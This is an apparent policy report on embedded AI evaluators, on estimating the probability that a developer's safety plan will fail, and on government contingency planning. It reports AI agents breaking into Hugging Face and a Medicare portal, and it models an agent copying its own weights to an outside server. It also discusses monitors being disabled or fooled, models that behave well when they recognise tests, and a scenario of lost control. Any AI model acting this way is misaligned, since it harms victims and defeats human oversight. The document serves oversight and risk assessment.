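Evaluators with access to a company's systems, staff and documents can check each against the others. For example, an evaluator may read in a document that a person reviews every alert, then find in the logs that a filter discards most of them first. But employees may talk differently when an evaluator is in the room, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see.

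A fixed stay is easier to plan, but evaluators may drop an unexpected finding because they are due to leave. A company that picks the dates may also invite them when it expects good results. Surprise visits, which are normal in food hygiene and international nuclear safeguards, would give the company less chance to prepare, but it would have to arrange vetting and secure equipment at short notice. Continuous assessment avoids most of these problems and lets evaluators check that a fix still works months later. However, evaluators may become friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. The argument for continuous presence seems strong given that the OpenAI investigators needed three times as long as planned to answer a narrow set of questions.

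Before the findings were published, developers could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but they couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting others. Charnock and colleagues also discuss, but recommend against, an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings entirely and disclose only that an assessment had happened. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would hear least about the worst results.

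Quarterly reports would help the public a great deal, but they are too slow to warn a government. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview before the announcement, for example, could have fallen entirely between two reports. Officials would need to hear about some findings sooner, which makes escalation the most important of the seven questions for a monitoring unit. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go to government only in exceptional cases, after the company's own safety lead and board have failed to deal with a problem. They expect even this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, and they leave open which findings should trigger it.

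### What the companies promised and what they have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the six companies' pledge to hire outside auditors, which they signed at the White House later that month, was weaker and entirely voluntary.

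The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

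Anthropic has since come fairly close to what it promised, at least with one evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's basic design). The limit on architecture could matter because Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether changes in architecture make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

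Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.
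- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

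These projects are useful, but they give assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

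Conversations with staff are also hard to use. According to terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a government, this is probably the most serious omission, since a minister who has read a company's safety plan needs to know whether the company is carrying it out.

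OpenAI's employees may also be wary of saying much. The company dismissed three of them in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who have heard the dismissed workers' account may avoid evaluators.

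### Secrets, cost and liability

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Evaluators inside a company overhear conversations and see work that has nothing to do with their task, and they may later work for a rival. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure could make evaluators harder to find, because so few people are qualified.

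Other industries have found ways to manage this. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms provided by the bank and have read-only access to relevant systems. International nuclear inspectors visit agreed points within a facility, and the country concerned must consent to each inspector. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits for AI, such as company-managed devices, logs of what evaluators open and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They point out that an evaluator under such restrictions might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to go straight to a rival. On-site work can also be safer than remote testing, because the developer doesn't have to send login details to an organisation that may be easier to hack. One evaluator, METR, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

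A trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company trains a model are commercially valuable, but they may also explain why the model cheats. Locked rooms and waiting periods don't resolve this conflict, so the right to challenge a redaction is important.

Cost is a weaker objection. A developer has to provide equipment, supervision and engineers' time, but it already does much of this for every new employee. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an assessment that prevented one such incident would save enough to fund many more assessments. The burden is heavier for evaluators, who may have to give up other testing and research to staff a permanent team.

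Liability is more difficult. Evaluators' notes could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of any legal demand and seek confidential treatment, but they can't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with the risk that an assessment uncovers something damaging, since assessments are meant to find problems. They also recognise that a voluntary system is unfair, because companies that invite scrutiny take on legal risks that less open competitors avoid. This unfairness is a good reason to require assessments of all developers.

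### Private evaluators or public inspectors?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. One reason they give is that this avoids relying entirely on governments to have enough skill, staff and speed. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

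They are probably right about skill, since few ministries could have done the work at Anthropic or OpenAI. But even expert evaluators have trouble interpreting their findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Government inspectors would have the same problem, and a private evaluator with good access will often do the technical work better.

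The evaluators' independence is a bigger concern. Developers currently choose their evaluators, and OpenAI in many cases approves each team member, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Nuclear safeguards show that inspection can be serious even when the inspected party has some control over who the inspectors are. The greater weakness is that a developer can drop an evaluator or hire a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors.

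Payment raises a similar problem. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free computing credits, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Anthropic will pay directly for work by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Public inspectors also depend partly on industry money, because the NRC and the OCC charge fees to the companies they supervise. But a plant or bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding, so whether a company can withhold the money matters more than where the money comes from.

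Private evaluators are least able to replace public inspectors at informing the government. An NRC resident's findings go to the NRC, whereas the full report in the Anthropic exercise went to the company. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to boards and executives, but to regulators only "in some cases". They would also create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help a government judge whether to trust a published report, but officials still wouldn't know what the company had removed from it.

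A monitoring unit without legal powers could negotiate for some of the information it lacks. It could ask developers to let officials with suitable clearance read the unredacted reports on company premises, which would reduce the risk of leaks. It could also ask to place one official with an evaluation team, to learn the systems and hear about problems as they arise. Most usefully, it could agree with developers and evaluators on a short list of findings that evaluators must report to government the same day, such as a model operating outside the company's control or the theft of a model. Evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements will need written permission in advance to report these findings.

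## Estimating the probability that a safety plan works

A minister who hears that evaluators have found gaps in a company's monitoring will want to know how likely the company's safety plan is to fail. Somebody in the monitoring unit has to turn the evidence from interviews and embedded assessments into an answer, which is clearest as a probability.

A usable estimate of whether a safety plan will work specifies the harm and the period, and assumes that the developer follows the plan. Without a stated period, an official thinking about the next model and one thinking about the next decade could give very different numbers and both be right. The unit might, for example, estimate the probability that none of a company's models runs outside the company's control for more than a day in 2027, provided the company does everything it has promised. It should then separately estimate how likely the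 company is to keep those promises.

Governments need both numbers because they call for different responses. A legal duty to follow the plan might help if the plan is good but the company will probably abandon it under pressure, but would achieve little if the plan would fail even when followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the kind of lapse that the second number should cover. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters weren't running on contractors' conversations. An estimate that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong for eleven months, however good the filters were. The unit also has to decide in advance which lapses count as abandoning the plan, since few companies will follow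 every line of their plans.

To get the overall probability of avoiding the harm, the unit needs a third number, the probability of avoiding it if the company doesn't follow the plan. Suppose the harm is 90% likely to be avoided if the company follows the plan and 70% likely if it doesn't, and there is a 60% chance that it will. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. The unit can also use the third number to avoid giving a plan too much credit. If a model is too weak to cause the harm, any plan will have a 99% chance of "working", but the third number will be about 99% too.

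### Grading safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These percentages measure whether a framework contains certain commitments, not the probability that the company's plan will work. They don't measure how good the commitments are or whether the company keeps them, so a company could score well with safeguards that fail, or badly because it writes little down.

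The grades help explain why the probability is hard to estimate. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so the unit will often have to define the harm itself. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so a company could be following its plan whether or not it paused. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a plan could become weaker without anyone editing it. Before making an estimate, the unit should ask the developer what it would do in several specific cases and treat the answers as part of the plan.

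### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers can't count accidents that have never happened, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures. Its best-known tool is the fault tree. An analyst writes the accident at the top, lists the failures that could lead directly to it, and repeats this for each failure until reaching ones whose probability somebody can estimate. If the failures must all happen to cause the accident, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap. An event tree works in the other direction, from an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it.

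Suppose the accident is that an AI agent copies its own model to an outside server and nobody stops it. In a given year, there is a 10% chance that an agent tries and a 10% chance that the company's access controls let it through. The staff can then fail to respond because the monitoring software misses the attempt (20%) or because they ignore its alert (10% of the remaining 80%). Together these make 28%, so the chance of the accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.28, or about 1 in 360. These figures are invented, but they show how the tree helps to compare remedies. Halving the attempts that the software misses would cut the risk by about a third, slightly more than getting staff to respond to every alert would.

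Multiplying in this way assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. Failures within a single company often aren't independent, because the same deadlines, managers and shortages can contribute to several of them.

### Calm years and pressured years

Suppose a safety plan has four steps, all of which must succeed: the company notices that a model is dangerous, it has a suitable safeguard ready, it applies the safeguard even if this delays a release, and the safeguard works. If the steps are independent and their probabilities of success are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the plan's probability of success is their product, about 0.40.

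Now suppose calm years and pressured years are equally likely. Every step is less likely to succeed in a pressured year, such as one in which a rival has just released a better model.

| Step | Calm year | Pressured year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Have a safeguard ready | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Apply it despite the delay | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Safeguard holds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
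| All four | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the plan now succeeds with a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.40. If one step succeeds, the year is more likely to be calm, so the other steps are more likely to succeed too. An analyst who multiplied the averages would be too pessimistic overall but far too optimistic about pressured years, when the plan nearly always fails.

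The same example shows how a company's good record can mislead. In the third step, the company decides whether to follow its plan. In the years when it does, the other three steps all succeed 70% of the time, partly because most of those years are calm. If a law made the company apply its safeguards every year and changed nothing else, the plan would succeed only 61% of the time, because the company would also be following it in all the pressured years. The unit should therefore estimate how well the plan would work if the company always followed it, as well as how well it works when the company chooses to.

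A shared cause of failure has the opposite effect on backup safeguards, where harm occurs only if all of them fail. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time. But if they depend on the same security team, each might fail 2% of the time in calm years and 18% in pressured ones. If the two kinds of year are equally common, each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, but the chance that both fail is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 1.64%. With a third safeguard of the same kind, the chance that all three fail would be 0.29%, nearly three times the 0.10% found by multiplying their average failure rates. The error from assuming independence therefore grows as a company adds safeguards.

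The unit won't be able to measure these connections precisely, but it can ask what would make two safeguards fail in the same week and do the calculation with and without that cause.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reader has to consider both the risk it estimates and the chance that the argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that when experts calculate that a risk is extremely small, the chance of a flaw in the calculation may matter more than the result. The paper uses the example of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

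Suppose a company argues that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a certain harm. Officials are 95% confident in the argument and think the risk would be 10% if it were wrong. Their estimate should then be 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%, which is six times the company's figure. If the company did more work and reduced its claim to 1 in 10,000, the officials' estimate would fall only to 0.51%. With the original claim, raising their confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would reduce the estimate to 0.2%. An outside check of the reasoning is therefore worth more here than a lower claimed risk.

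Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect their behaviour in most situations, without the company knowing. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, a review of the actual training, and tests of the models' alignment. Each line alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

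Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could distort both the alignment tests and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and acknowledges that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

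### Reactors, shuttles and banks

The best-known probabilistic risk assessment is the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published in 1975. It put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger from 100 nuclear plants to that from meteorites. Critics thought it dealt badly with the possibility that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once. This had happened in March of that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire.

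A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated margins of error, a factor of about five in either direction, were much too small. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before part of the core melted at Three Mile Island.

But the Lewis group considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a stuck valve and operators' mistakes. The study was thus more useful for finding a plant's weaknesses than for estimating its overall safety, and the same will probably be true of any estimate for an AI company.

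A risk estimate can depend heavily on whom officials ask. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A later NASA analysis put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 10. Feynman also criticised managers for treating earlier flights that had survived damage to the rocket seals as evidence that the damage was safe.

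Bank regulation offers a precedent for judging a plan without estimating its probability of success. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required large banks to write "resolution plans" explaining how they could go bankrupt without a government rescue or a wider panic. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation assessed the plans of eight of the largest banks. They found that five, including those of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. They disagreed about the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The regulators listed the deficiencies and gave the five banks until October to fix them. In December they decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed its deficiencies, and restricted its growth.

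A monitoring unit could publish this kind of verdict on an AI company's plan more easily than a probability, and the company would know what to fix. But a minister couldn't tell from a verdict of "credible" whether the chance of failure is 2% or 30%. A credible plan may also go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead.

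### Current estimates for AI

Most current estimates of the risk from frontier models are in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

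Officials can see from this that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent had the same problem in 1951, after his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. An official used to that scale might read Anthropic's "very unlikely" as a one in ten chance, which may not be what the company meant. The unit should ask developers what number they mean and, if they won't give one, whether they would accept "less than 1%".

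Outside reviewers have found the conclusions of these reports more convincing than the arguments for them. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR (2026) came to a similar view of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about model use inside the company. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A monitoring unit that reviews a company's report should likewise record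 separately whether it accepts the conclusion and whether the company has shown it to be true.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents could cause harm, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. These questions are roughly the branches of a fault tree, but METR didn't put probabilities on them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. However, they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

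The evidence on safeguards shows why it would have been hard to give a single probability. METR's David Rein needed only modest effort to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models, which do their hardest reasoning in readable text, would find the same attack very difficult. The chance that the monitors fail therefore depends heavily on whether models continue to do their hardest reasoning in readable text.

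METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible" in the coming months. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning looks prescient, but nobody can score its accuracy because METR didn't give a probability or a deadline.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated the chance that AI systems take control from humans under different levels of effort to prevent it. He put it at 7% under Plan A, in which countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety. It rose to about 45% under Plan D, in which a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and to 75% under Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated effort. His estimates, like the two recommended above, separate how well a plan would work from how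 likely anyone is to carry it out.

Greenblatt calls his figures tentative, and by July 2026 his number for Plan A had risen to about 19%. The earlier, lower figure seems to have been for a nearly ideal version of the plan. Since this large increase seems to come mainly from different assumptions about how well the plan is carried out, a unit using such figures has to find out exactly what assumptions are behind them.

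Other well-known numbers measure something else. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one researcher's estimate. The researcher was talking about AI in general, while Anthropic's rating of "low" applied to its own current models, so the two don't contradict each other. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic was stating directly that the plan could fail, but companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

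No government body appears to have published a probability that a frontier developer's safety plan will work. The closest is probably a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. It included informal estimates by lab staff, ranging from 4% to 20%, of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects in 2024. These were the opinions of a few employees about AI in general, and the department did not adopt them. California now receives summaries of assessments of internal use, but the companies write those assessments themselves.

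Governments publish probabilities for other dangers. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25%, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published accident probabilities for reactors. Some governments may have made estimates for AI companies and kept them secret. Publishing an estimate could move a company's share price and make its staff less willing to talk to the monitoring unit. The unit could share its estimates within government and publish them after a year or two, when outsiders could compare them with what had happened.

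### Are the numbers just guesses?

There are no data on how often companies that follow a safety plan still end in disaster. Sceptics can fairly object that the probability of each step is somebody's opinion, and that multiplying the four together gives another opinion that looks like a measurement. The list of steps may also be incomplete, and estimating the listed steps carefully won't correct for a failure that nobody thought of. Ministers will remember the number and forget the caveats, as readers of the Reactor Safety Study remembered its comparison with meteorites. A low number could be worse than none if it leads a government to stop preparing.

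Officials who refuse to estimate how likely a safety plan is to work still act on some view of the risk. A minister who does nothing about a company's plan is acting as if it will probably work. A written estimate at least lets colleagues see which step the minister is relying on and argue about it.

Asking several people to make the estimate independently, then comparing their reasons before combining the results, can make it less arbitrary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar suggestion for a possible government-run AI project, in which a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. A monitoring unit could have two or three such teams, including one from outside government. Disagreement between them would be useful, as it was when the two American bank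 regulators reached different conclusions about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

Estimators may agree only because they read the same reports and know the same people, and estimators who disagree may never converge. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. An average would have hidden the roughly eightfold difference between these well-informed groups.

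Scoring gives officials some basis for deciding whom to trust. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose two officials answer four questions about the next six months:

| Question | Official A | Official B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company publish its risk report on time? | 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes |
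| Will outside testers get past its main safeguard? | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Will one of its agents break into another company? | 0.2 | 0.05 | No |
| Will its next model cross its own danger threshold? | 0.6 | 0.9 | No |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.326 | |

A's score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36) ÷ 4, or 0.125. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and B, who sounded more certain, did worse than that. Four questions are too few to judge anybody, but a unit that asked fifty a year could also check its calibration, meaning whether things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

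Scoring can't test the main estimate directly. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 10% a year, it would take 29 years for the chance of having seen no catastrophe to fall below 5%. Accuracy on nearer events may not carry over to the main estimate either. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 tournament in 2025, it found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on extinction. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 AI forecasters in 2025. This is a good reason to listen to him about next year's models, but much weaker support for his 45% estimate. The unit will learn more from scoring forecasts about steps in the plan, such as whether a safeguard will pass testing.

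The same check found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Specialists had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25% and superforecasters about 10%. A unit should expect its own staff to make the same mistake and be particularly doubtful of plans that rely on anticipating a dangerous capability well before it arrives.

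It is more honest to express such uncertainty as a range than as a single number, although the Reactor Safety Study shows that ranges can be too narrow. A range is also often enough for a decision. Suppose that preparing for the failure of a company's plan would cost £10 million and save £200 million if the plan failed. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5%. If the unit's range is 10–60%, the government should prepare, and narrowing the range would not change that decision. If it is 1–20%, the unit should find out which step the disagreement is about and pay for a better test of that step.

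## Contingency plans for when safety measures fail

A government that gives a developer's safety plan a 10% chance of failing still has to decide what it would do if it failed. A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what in a specific emergency, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent that its developer can't stop.

Forecasts and long-range scenarios can look like contingency plans, but they don't set out a response. A forecast gives only a probability. The UK government's five scenarios for AI in 2030 run from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", but a duty officer couldn't use them to decide what to do if an agent escaped. An official quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* hoped they would become a shared baseline for long-term planning.

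The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* comes closer. It gives the likelihood and potential impact of the most serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and a lead department that must make sure suitable plans exist.

But a government can list a risk without planning for it. In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told Parliament that the 2025 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage gradually, and that the science department's own AI register included loss of control. Eight days later, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government. According to Parallel Parliament, he described AISI's research and a fund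 of up to £27 million for further studies, but did not describe any such mechanism.

Companies' incident procedures set out how staff should stop a model and whom they should inform. Some companies also rehearse disasters. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) describes worst-case preparations by leading AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting banks, telecommunications, power or water, and the preparations also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. If a rogue AI disrupted the power supply, a government would need to spend the day after finding out which hospitals had lost power.

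### Three scenarios from 2024

Wasil and colleagues divide emergency handling into three stages: detection, when officials receive information about a threat; escalation, when they recognise the threat and pass the information to someone senior; and response, when the government acts in time and with some effect. They tested the US government of 2024 against three hypothetical emergencies, each of which exposed a different weakness.

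In the first scenario, a developer's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest the model can tell when it is being evaluated, and the safety team asks for a slowdown. The company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival. The models take over more and more of the research until staff no longer understand it, and the company loses control. Employees could have warned officials early, but the government had no routine way of asking them. Even a warning might not have led to action. Officials have heard of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, but rank it below other threats. A junior official who took the warning seriously might not know whom to tell.

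In the second emergency, a foreign state steals a powerful model. The developer has paused work on the model until it has better safeguards, and intelligence agencies have noticed that the state may be planning a theft. An insider then helps the state take the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Detection has worked fairly well here, but the government has few options left once the theft is complete. Before the theft, it could have locked down the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker or disrupted its hacking operations.

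In the third scenario, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, with safeguards meant to prevent that use. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around them. This time, government scientists have studied the danger and briefed their superiors, but officials have little understanding of how the government should intervene.

Better detection would therefore have helped most in the first scenario. In the other two, officials had some warning but lacked a plan or the power to act on it.

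Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours of a loss of control, the government should halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. For the theft and biological weapon scenarios, they discuss only prevention, since nobody can "unrelease" a model. This gives up too early, because officials could still warn the companies that make DNA to order, tell hospitals what symptoms to look for, and check their stocks of medicines. A plan for a dangerous public release would mostly consist of measures like these to protect potential victims.

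Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly describes extensive research on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

### Two incidents in 2026

Neither of the year's two best-known incidents matches the 2024 scenarios closely, but both tested the same three stages.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August.

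The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer knew it was responsible. A government plan that began with a call from the developer would have started nine days after the attack began. Anyone who relied on published reports had to wait another 37 days for a detailed account.

The other incident took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

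Narayan, citing the Australian government, said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed and there was no evidence of wider compromise, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. But Australian officials couldn't begin their own checks until September. If the agent had taken records or left a way back in, the delay would have made the damage worse.

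The two incidents call for different remedies. Requiring victims to report attacks would have done little for Australia, where the government was the victim and learned of the problem from the developer. In the first days of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI hadn't yet connected its agents to it, so a reporting duty on developers would have done little at that stage. A contingency plan needs to start when either the victim or the developer notices a problem.

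### Which gaps have closed

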